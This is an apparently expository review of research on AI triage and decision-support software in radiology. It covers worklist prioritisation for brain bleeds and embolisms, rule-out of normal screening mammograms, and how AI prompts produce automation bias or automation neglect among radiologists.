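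One of the largest improvements in Basel was among patients without bleeding, whose average turnaround in the emergency department during working hours fell from 205 to 167 minutes. The software had no bleed to flag in these patients, though it could have helped by reassuring doctors. The study period also ran into the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how the hospital worked. Such a large drop in patients without bleeding makes it harder to credit the software with the seven minutes saved in patients with bleeding.

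The software also missed some types of bleeding more often than others. Its overall sensitivity was 87.2%, but it flagged only 74 of 107 subdural bleeds (between the brain and its outer covering) and 24 of 31 acute subarachnoid bleeds (on the brain's surface). Seyam and colleagues warned that the tool could create a false sense of security. They recommended leaving the most severe trauma cases out of the AI analysis, because a radiologist already reads those at the scanner.

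In 2024, Savage and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham published a prospective study of a similar pop-up. Radiologists read 3,716 head CTs without the tool in May and June 2021 and 6,238 with it from September to December. According to *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* in Radiology Business, the average turnaround to a final report for scans with bleeding was 147.1 minutes without the tool and 149.9 with it. Accuracy was 99.5% without it and 99.2% with it, not a significant difference. Sensitivity was 98.6% without it and 98.9% with it.

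Specificity was 99.8% without the tool and 99.3% with it. Among 1,000 patients without bleeding, radiologists would report about two false bleeds without the tool and seven with it. We would expect this drop in specificity if radiologists accepted some of the false alerts. But the study wasn't randomised, and as Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* notes, the researchers mainly re-evaluated scans on which the report and the AI disagreed. When a radiologist accepts a false alert, the two agree, so the review would have missed many of these commission errors.

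The software's maker, Aidoc, objected that the study measured the wrong interval, because radiologists often communicate a bleed verbally long before they finalise the report. This is a reasonable objection to the turnaround result, although Seyam and colleagues measured the time to verbal communication and found only a small change. Aidoc also pointed out that it had updated the algorithm since 2021. A better detector might issue fewer false alerts, but the pop-up would still appear outside the worklist, which Savage and colleagues suspected was the problem.

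### Why the same kind of software saves time in one hospital and not in another

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) helps explain these conflicting results. The study analysed 11,252 chest CTs from the University of Chicago, taken for suspected pulmonary embolism between 2018 and 2022. Aidoc's software moved the scans it flagged for embolism ahead of all others. The study measured turnaround from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report. The researchers also put the department's arrival rates and reading times into their queueing model to predict the time saved.

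| | Working hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between new scans | 2.17 min | 3.19 min |
| Utilisation with three radiologists (calculated from the study's inputs) | 95% | 64% |
| Mean turnaround for embolisms before AI | 68.9 min | 44.8 min |
| Mean turnaround for embolisms with AI | 46.7 min | 42.0 min |
| Observed saving (95% interval) | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |
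| Predicted saving | 29.6 min | 2.1 min |

The same software in the same department saved about 22 minutes in busy hours and almost nothing in quieter ones. In the model, this difference comes from staffing and arrival rates. With a fourth radiologist during working hours, the predicted saving would fall close to zero. With one fewer radiologist at night and slightly fewer scans, it could approach an hour. Tests of triage software may therefore find a large benefit at a short-staffed hospital and none at a well-staffed one, even if the software is equally accurate in both.

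This explanation is plausible, but the match between prediction and observation isn't strong evidence for it. The researchers couldn't tell from timestamps how many radiologists were available, and the department estimated three or four. The prediction fits the working-hours result with three radiologists but not with four. The confidence intervals for the savings in working hours and off-hours also overlap, so the difference between them could partly be chance. The researchers also excluded almost a third of the original 16,579 scans because their completion times, which staff entered by hand, were later than the reports.

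In the Chicago data, radiologists read many scans that the embolism software didn't analyse. With the model's inputs, the software would flag only about one in 200 scans in the whole queue, so a missed embolism would wait barely longer than without triage. The long delays in the illustrative model occur only if the software flags a large part of the worklist, which is more likely when a hospital runs many algorithms or sets them to flag readily.

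Earlier embolism studies listed by Thompson and colleagues fit the idea that triage saves more time when queues are long. For patients with suspected embolism, a 2021 study found a saving of seven minutes, and two 2023 studies found savings of 12 and eight minutes. Only the 12-minute saving was statistically significant. Scans ordered for other reasons could wait in the queue for days. When such scans showed an embolism, one 2023 study found that triage cut the median turnaround from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148. But a 2024 study of these incidental embolisms found no significant change.

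Alerts can fail to save time for reasons other than queue length. An alert saves no waiting time if it arrives after the radiologist has opened the scan, and a pop-up saves none if the radiologist keeps reading scans in the same order. Hospitals may also sort urgent scans well enough without AI. For brain haemorrhage, the comparison by O'Neill and colleagues and the results from Basel and Alabama suggest that an alert does little to shorten turnaround unless it also reorders the worklist.

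### Rule-out: scans that no radiologist reads

Breast screening is the main test case for rule-out. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, and many European programmes have two radiologists read each one, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. If software could reliably identify many of the normal exams, it would save far more work than an alert can.

In a prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues evaluated the exams of 31,301 women under two strategies. One was standard double reading without AI. In the other, the program Transpara classified low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026). *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) gives the absolute rates.

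| | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (6.6 to 24.4) |
| Women recalled for more tests per 1,000 | 48 | 55 | +14.8% (9.0 to 20.6) |

Per 1,000 women, the AI strategy found one more cancer than standard reading and recalled about seven more women. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. Allegretto reports that the recall rate met the trial's criterion for noninferiority, meaning that it was not unacceptably higher than under standard reading, but according to the abstract, it did not meet that criterion.

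Every cancer that the AI strategy detected was in the third of exams that radiologists still read. Removing low-risk exams can't by itself reveal a cancer, so the gain must have come from a change in how radiologists read the remaining exams. They had AI support and knew that the software hadn't cleared these women. The net gain doesn't show how many cancers, if any, the AI strategy missed by classifying exams as normal. The paired design is useful because the women whom the software cleared still had a standard double reading, which could find some of those cancers but wouldn't take place in routine use.

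Other research suggests that triage should reduce recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million exams. In the triage studies, cancer detection was about the same as with conventional reading (ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.07), and recalls were 11% lower. But 11 of the 13 studies were retrospective simulations. In one of these, by Yala and colleagues (2019), the software cleared low-risk exams and the simulation kept the radiologist's original decision on all the others, so it could remove recalls but not add any. In Córdoba, radiologists read the remaining exams afresh, so their decisions could change.

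Local recall rules may have amplified the effect. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, reports that the programme recalls a woman if either of her two radiologists wants to, with no discussion to settle disagreements. If AI support or a higher expected rate of cancer makes each radiologist slightly more suspicious, either one's suspicion is enough for a recall. A programme that resolves disagreements by consensus might have fewer additional recalls.

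Software can also reduce the number of readings while a person still reviews every exam. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, one radiologist read most exams and two read those with the highest AI risk scores. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result) per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This is good evidence that using fewer readers can be safe, but it doesn't show that it would be safe to have no one read an exam.

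### Where to set the rule-out threshold

A stricter definition of "low risk" spares radiologists less work but misses fewer cancers. The first studies were discouraging. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), a threshold that cut reading by 47% excluded 7% of the exams with cancer that radiologists would have caught. A more cautious threshold excluded 1% but cut reading by 17%. Newer estimates are better. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a retrospective Norwegian study in which triage could have reduced human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. The two studies used different exams and types of mammography, so better software may not explain all of the improvement.

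Counting the cancers in cleared exams isn't enough, however, because radiologists would have missed some of them too. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, therefore compare rule-out with what radiologists achieved without it. They applied Mirai, an open-source program that predicts breast cancer risk, to 114,229 mammograms, of which 864 were from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. For any threshold,

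extra missed cancers = *E* − *qH*

*E* is the number of cancers in cleared exams that radiologists had originally detected. *H* is the number of cancers in the remaining exams that radiologists had originally missed, and *q* is the share of these missed cancers that they would now find. Bernstein and colleagues emphasise that nobody knows *q*, and they use 30% as an example.

| | Clear exams with a score up to 0.05 | Clear exams with a score up to 0.20 |
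|---|---|---|
| Exams that no radiologist reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers in those exams | 49 | 223 |
| … that radiologists had detected (*E*) | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers in remaining exams that radiologists had missed (*H*) | 129 | 66 |
| Extra missed cancers if *q* = 10% | 17 | 134 |
| Extra missed cancers if *q* = 30% | None (about 9 fewer) | 121 |
| Extra missed cancers if *q* = 100% | None (99 fewer) | 75 |

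At the cautious threshold, radiologists would have to find about 23% of the cancers they had previously missed to make up for those the software wrongly cleared. That may be achievable. At the higher threshold, even finding all 66 would leave 75 more missed cancers than before. In these data, no improvement in reading could fully make up for the software's misses once it cleared more than about 60% of exams.

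The higher threshold is optimal by Youden's J, a standard statistical method. Youden's J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which makes little sense here because missing a cancer is much worse than reading one more normal mammogram. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead measure *q* with local radiologists, then choose the threshold at which there are no extra missed cancers.

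The higher threshold would also have reduced unnecessary recalls, because it would have cleared 5,803 of the 9,176 women whom radiologists had recalled but who turned out not to have cancer. This assumes that radiologists wouldn't recall more of the remaining women, but in Córdoba total recalls rose.

These figures come from one hospital system and one program, and they illustrate the method rather than recommend a threshold. Mirai used only standard mammograms, while radiologists sometimes also had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The largest uncertainty is still *q*, which depends on how radiologists behave when the mix of exams changes.

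### When disease becomes less rare

People who search images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who hardly ever find anything may give up sooner, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Both tendencies could affect radiologists in breast screening, who may read more than a hundred normal exams for every cancer.

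Rule-out raises the prevalence of cancer in the remaining exams. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, it would rise from one cancer in 132 exams to one in 90 at the cautious threshold and one in 45 at the higher one. In Córdoba, radiologists detected cancer in about one in 159 women under standard reading, and in about one in 50 of the women whose exams they read under the AI strategy.

Radiologists should find more cancers if higher prevalence makes them search longer or accept weaker evidence. Searching longer may add few false positives, but accepting weaker evidence should also lead them to recall more healthy women. Bernstein and colleagues mention both gains and unnecessary recalls as possible consequences, and suggest two other possible causes. Radiologists with fewer exams to read may perform better on each, and those who know that the software kept an exam may be more inclined to see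 something on it. The second effect would be a form of automation bias, even if the software marked nothing on the image.

The Córdoba results suggest that prevalence isn't the whole explanation. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* reports that the trial included 17,333 standard mammograms and 13,968 tomosynthesis exams. The AI strategy cut the workload by 62.1% for standard mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis, so the cancers should have become more concentrated in both. Yet detection and recalls rose only for standard mammography, by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and 1.3 percentage points, and stayed stable for tomosynthesis. AI support may have helped more with standard mammograms, where overlapping tissue can hide a tumour.

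Reordering a worklist could have the opposite effect on the scans without an alert. If the VA put all the head CTs with an alert first, its radiologists would then read a long series in which reported bleeding was about a quarter as common as usual (0.7% of scans instead of 2.7%). A bleed that the software had missed would wait longer in that series, and the radiologist who opened the scan would have less reason to expect a bleed, because the scan had no alert and came after many normal ones.

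No triage trial described here isolates this effect. For mammography, Bernstein and colleagues propose an experiment in which radiologists read exams without AI and then with rule-out at several thresholds. A similar experiment with head CTs could present the same scans in different orders and count how many unflagged bleeds radiologists miss in each order.

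## Concurrent support: AI output shown during the read

During concurrent support, the AI output can be a prompt on a suspicious region, a score for that region or a suggested category for the whole exam. Many tools mark a region only if its score passes a threshold, so the radiologist can infer from a scan with no prompts that no region passed it. Most of the experiments use mammograms, where the main decision is whether to recall a woman for more tests.

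### How a prompt changes the search and the decision

To catch a cancer, a radiologist has to look at it, recognise it as abnormal and judge it suspicious enough for a recall. AI output can affect all three steps.

A prompt draws the radiologist's eyes to one region. This helps if the cancer is there, but it may leave less time for the rest of the breast. Radiologists can also look at something without noticing it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. The experiment did not involve AI, but a prompt could narrow attention in a similar way.

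AI output can also change the decision about a region that the radiologist has seen. In a standard model of such decisions, the radiologist recalls a woman if

probability of cancer ÷ probability of no cancer > cost of an unnecessary recall ÷ cost of a missed cancer

If a missed cancer is 30 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, a recall is worthwhile once the probability of cancer exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3%. A high AI score raises the radiologist's estimate of that probability, and a low score or a missing prompt lowers it. The AI can also change the threshold for recall. A radiologist who expects to be blamed for dismissing a true prompt will treat that miss as worse, and will recall women with marked regions at a lower probability of cancer.

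Finally, the output can affect when the radiologist stops searching. Suppose the AI marks 90% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy women's exams unmarked. The odds of cancer in an unmarked exam are then a ninth of what they were before the AI result (10% ÷ 90%). It is partly reasonable for radiologists to search unmarked exams for less time, but this makes them more likely to miss the 10% of cancers that the AI missed.

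### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on what radiologists do when an AI suggests the wrong category for a mammogram. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category, on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

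Sánchez gives the share of correct ratings for each group. The last column shows each group's estimated overall score on the 40 mammograms, assuming these percentages apply to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Estimated overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
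| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion without opening the images would have scored 70%. By this estimate, the inexperienced radiologists scored lower than that and the very experienced ones barely higher. They disagreed with some correct suggestions and accepted many wrong ones.

The fall from about 80% to 20% compares wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, correct advice would have raised that by about 15 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 45. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

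The AI was simulated. As Sánchez points out, the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than they would see in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

The effect probably isn't specific to mammography or even to AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians in another experiment followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even when told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a study in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

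### Cancers without a prompt

Dratsch and colleagues tested wrong suggestions. A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real AI product and also tested what happens when it fails to mark a cancer. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with software from Lunit, which scored regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

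| Mammograms | Number | Measure | Median without AI | Median with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI missed the cancer | 14 | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| AI gave a false positive | 14 | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

Each row has 14 mammograms. The typical reader found ten of the cancers unaided and between five and six with the AI. Among the false positives, they cleared three women unaided and between five and six with the AI.

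Sensitivity fell because readers made more omission errors. More surprisingly, specificity rose, even though false prompts might be expected to cause false recalls. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that may help explain this. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked a region for recall. With AI, which placed two prompts with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10, only two readers did. The prompts counted as a false positive because all three scores reached the study's threshold of 10. But a score of 35 out of 100 could reassure a reader who was already worried about that region, and the lack of prompts elsewhere could reassure a reader worried about another part of the breast.

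Readers recalled fewer women in both groups of mammograms when they had the AI. This looks like a higher threshold for recall, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

Eye tracking suggests that the search also changed, but only slightly. In exams where the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why they found little more than half as many cancers with the AI. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, but an average over the whole exam can't show this, because fixations near the cancer could have fallen much more.

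Fixations were also slightly shorter with the AI (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56) on mammograms with false positives. AuntMinnie reports this result for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract reports it for the false positives. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the study that also links the result to false positives, interpreting the shorter fixations as a "quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts.

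According to the same passage, correct AI suggestions didn't alter fixations. This is odd, because readers can't tell whether a missing prompt is correct, so it should make them search less whether or not there is a cancer. But the AI correctly found nothing on only six normal mammograms, too few to rule out a similar change.

### How far the missed-cancer result carries over to screening

Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors in their test set. Of its 60 mammograms, 40 showed cancer, and the AI had caught 26 of those, a sensitivity of 65%. It was correct on only six of the 20 normal mammograms. Of the 20 mammograms the study classed as AI-negative, 14 showed cancer. In screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, a negative AI result is nearly always right.

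Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, and the AI marks 54 of the cancers. If sensitivity on the other six fell from 71% to 39%, readers would miss about two more. AI support would still come out ahead if the prompts helped them find more than two additional cancers among the 54. In general, let *s* be the share of cancers that the AI marks and *g* the gain in sensitivity on those cancers, in percentage points:

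net change in sensitivity = *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × 32

For the AI to help overall, *g* would have to exceed 17 points at the test set's *s* of 65%, but only 3.6 points at an *s* of 90%. This assumes that the 32-point loss stays the same in screening, which nobody has shown.

The loss could be larger in screening practice. Readers who have seen an AI perform well for months have more reason to trust it than Taib and colleagues' readers, who had little exposure to AI. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in the test set, so the low-prevalence effect could make misses more common. But the loss could be smaller if the cancers in the test set were unusually easy to dismiss.

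Another problem is that everyone read without AI first and with AI second. If readers had become less inclined to recall women on a second reading, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen even without the software. Remembering the mammograms could also have affected their decisions. Taib and colleagues could have separated these effects from the AI's by having half the readers start with the AI, or by adding a second reading without it. A drop of 32 points is large for an order effect, but the order could explain part of it.

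Large-scale evidence from screening is more encouraging. In the MASAI trial, according to Sánchez, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was the same. The AI also determined how many radiologists read each exam, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of seeing its output. But any omission errors the AI caused were too few to cancel out the benefits of the whole system.

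### When a narrower search improves detection

The same change in gaze can help if the AI marks the right place. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
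| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time fixating on the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

The AUC is the probability that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without. Its rise from 0.93 to 0.97 means that radiologists got better at telling the two apart, since a change of threshold alone wouldn't raise the AUC. The evidence for better recall decisions is weaker, because sensitivity and specificity both rose, but not significantly.

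With AI support, radiologists covered about 14% less of the breast, in relative terms, and spent almost a quarter more time on the lesion. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it was efficient because the AI usually pointed to the right region. If the AI had missed the cancer, a radiologist who searched less of the breast would have been less likely to find it. In *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers told AuntMinnie that the benefit depends on accurate AI and warned radiologists not to rely on it too much.

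The Dutch and British results are compatible. Gommers and colleagues measured the average effect over all their mammograms, while Taib and colleagues' main results come from mammograms the AI got wrong. The Dutch averages could include a loss of sensitivity on cancers without a prompt, if gains on cancers with a prompt outweighed it.

The AI also didn't help radiologists reach the lesion sooner, so the extra time they spent on the lesion may have gone into checking. Whether AI speeds up the search may depend on the task. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), readers found the lesion faster when the software drew a box around it. They also looked at the lesion for longer and spent more time on the whole image.

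### False prompts and unnecessary follow-up

A false prompt may cause harm just by making the radiologist less sure that the patient is healthy. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested this with brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without a commercial AI. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a normal structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

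This study avoided the fixed order of the mammography study. In each session, readers used the AI for one set of scans and not for the other, and at least four weeks later they switched the sets. They didn't know the purpose of the study, and they looked at the AI's marks before the original images. Before the sessions, they saw five true positives meant to build trust in the tool.

The table shows how each group of three readers rated the ten falsely marked places, for a total of 30 ratings per group.

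| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm" without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm" with the false prompt | Follow-up MRI recommended, without AI → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 → 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 → 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 → 6 |

Among inexperienced readers, false prompts more than doubled the number of follow-up MRI scans recommended. These readers also found all of the aneurysms with the AI, compared with 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant in this small sample. The other two groups had less to gain because they already found at least 94% of the aneurysms without the AI. Their ratings of the false prompts didn't change significantly.

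In routine use, false prompts would be much more common than true ones. Kim and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 2%, with sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 83.5%, only about one in nine AI findings would be an aneurysm. If even a small share of the false findings led to more scans, the extra work could be substantial.

Two readers said they would feel compelled to recommend follow-up for an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that AI findings also unsettle referring doctors, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing. In these cases, radiologists may assess the image correctly but still change their recommendation because disagreeing with the AI could have legal consequences or require justification. Training them to recognise false prompts therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

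Checking the image protects readers less well against false prompts that look more like cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false positives caused by large benign calcifications on mammograms and 46% of those caused by tiny ones, but only 21% of those caused by benign masses. A large calcification often looks harmless on close inspection, while a benign mass can resemble a cancer.

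### Prompt count and reading time

In Taib and colleagues' study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no prompts and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Over 100 mammograms, that difference adds up to 15 minutes.

The comparison is between different mammograms, so the prompts may not have caused all of the extra reading time. A mammogram with many dense or irregular areas takes longer to read and probably also triggers more prompts. Researchers could isolate the effect of the prompts by showing the same mammogram with different numbers of them. Prompts probably still add some time, because a careful reader has to check each one.

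AI's total effect on reading time also depends on how much time it saves elsewhere. Gommers and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time for mammograms (29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it). In the aneurysm study, AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, even though half the scans had a false prompt. Readers had to follow small arteries through many slices, so knowing where to look could save more time than on a mammogram.

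Readers may have saved some of that time by searching the unmarked arteries less thoroughly. Many assumed that the software's makers had optimised it for high sensitivity, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues didn't test what happens when it misses one, so the study can't show whether the faster readings were as safe.

Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers without adding prompts, since readers may dismiss false ones. With the same software, these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to mark more cancers also marks more healthy tissue.

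### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023), reached a different conclusion. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists used a slider to give their own, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

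The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had assessed every patient without the AI. Against this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions moved the participants' probability estimates towards them but didn't improve accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. AI assistance helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident.

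To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. Agarwal and colleagues found automation neglect, meaning that *b* was smaller than *d*. They call the opposite case, where *b* is larger than *d*, automation bias.

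They also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. An ideal reasoner would ask how much the prediction adds to what the radiologist has already seen.

A hypothetical example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely with the disease as without it. Once we account for what the radiologist has already seen, the output is only 1.5 times as likely with the disease as without it.

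| How the radiologist uses the AI | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see it | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Treats it as independent, full weight (*b* = 1) | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Treats it as independent, reduced weight (*b* = 0.5) | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Accounts for the overlap, full weight (correct) | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |

The radiologist in the third row shows automation neglect but still ends up with too high a probability. The unaided estimate of 20% was closer to the correct 27% than the assisted estimate of 43%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it. Some assisted readings are worse than unaided ones because radiologists treat the AI's prediction and their own assessment as independent.

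For this reason, they calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, made a related proposal in a 2025 editorial with Eric Topol, calling for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he said in an RSNA press release (2025). However, the calculation depends on how radiologists used this AI. The researchers also estimate that assisted reading would be best for many more patients if radiologists combined the information correctly.

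The reference standard is expert opinion rather than proof of disease, though the results held under several alternative definitions of it. The experiment is better protected against order effects than the mammography study because some participants saw each patient only once, and others saw the conditions in varying orders, at least two weeks apart. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality, which makes a large order effect in Taib and colleagues' study somewhat less likely, although the tasks were different.

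Doctors may also give AI findings too little weight in breast screening. In a UK study by Google, the National Health Service and Imperial College London, covered in tportal's *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka*, an AI served as one of two readers, and doctors settled disagreements. In 93 cases they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly identified. To know whether they gave the AI too little weight overall, we would also need the number of false positives they rightly dismissed.

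### Which radiologists are most affected

Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong AI output in both the Dratsch and the aneurysm experiments. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* summarizes a 2024 simulation that found the same pattern among six breast radiologists reading 200 mammograms. When the researchers made the AI output discordant and gave no explanation for it, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases, and the least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

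These groups are small. The aneurysm study had three readers at each level, so one unusually trusting resident could have changed its results considerably. Readers with different levels of experience also differ in other ways, such as specialisation and confidence.

Experience may protect against false prompts better than against missing ones. The very experienced aneurysm readers were not swayed by false prompts, and Taib and colleagues' mammography readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, did better on false positives with the AI than without it. But the same mammography readers missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. Paola Clauser pointed out this contrast in an editorial on the study, according to Hall. An expert can examine the spot a false prompt marks and reject it, but has no hint of where to look when a prompt is missing.

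Less specialised radiologists can also gain the most from good output, as the inexperienced aneurysm readers did. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. A hospital that withheld AI from inexperienced radiologists to protect them from its errors might therefore lose much of the benefit.

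Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* (2026), three radiologists looked for small breast cancers with and without AI. With AI, one radiologist's sensitivity fell from 88.2% to 81.6%, another's fell by 1.3 percentage points, and the third's stayed the same. The share of each radiologist's findings that were cancer rose by 9 to 11 points. None of the overall changes was statistically significant, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

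### Why experiments find both too much trust and too little

Part of the disagreement comes from what the experiments measure. In the earlier example, a radiologist recalls a woman if her probability of cancer is above about 3%. The radiologist sees a faint density and puts the probability at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which is enough for a recall. The AI leaves the region unmarked. If that result is independent evidence that divides the odds by nine, they fall to 1 to 81, or about 1.2%, and the radiologist correctly decides against a recall.

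Of 82 such women, 81 don't have cancer, and the AI has saved them an unnecessary recall. The other woman has cancer, and the radiologist would have recalled her without the AI. An experiment that included only cancers the AI missed would consist entirely of women like her. Even a radiologist who gave the AI exactly the right weight would do worse on them with AI than without it. So lower accuracy when the AI is wrong isn't enough to show that radiologists trust it too much. We also need to know how much they gain when it is right.

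A radiologist who gives the AI some weight, but too little on average, can still make an error by following it. The same radiologist can show both automation neglect, as Agarwal and colleagues use the term, and omission errors like those in the mammography study on the same day.

The tasks also differed. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw an answer on the scale they had to use, so they could accept it without further thought. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw a probability and had to produce their own, which may have encouraged them to adjust the AI's figure rather than copy it. When the AI places no prompts on a mammogram, the radiologist has nothing to accept or adjust and might not realise that the AI has influenced the search.

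Error rates and prior information may also matter. Dratsch and colleagues first showed participants ten correct suggestions in a row, which built trust, and then introduced errors into 30% of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues instead gave participants performance data and 50 examples of the AI's output. Only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate, so outright distrust is unlikely to explain most of the neglect.

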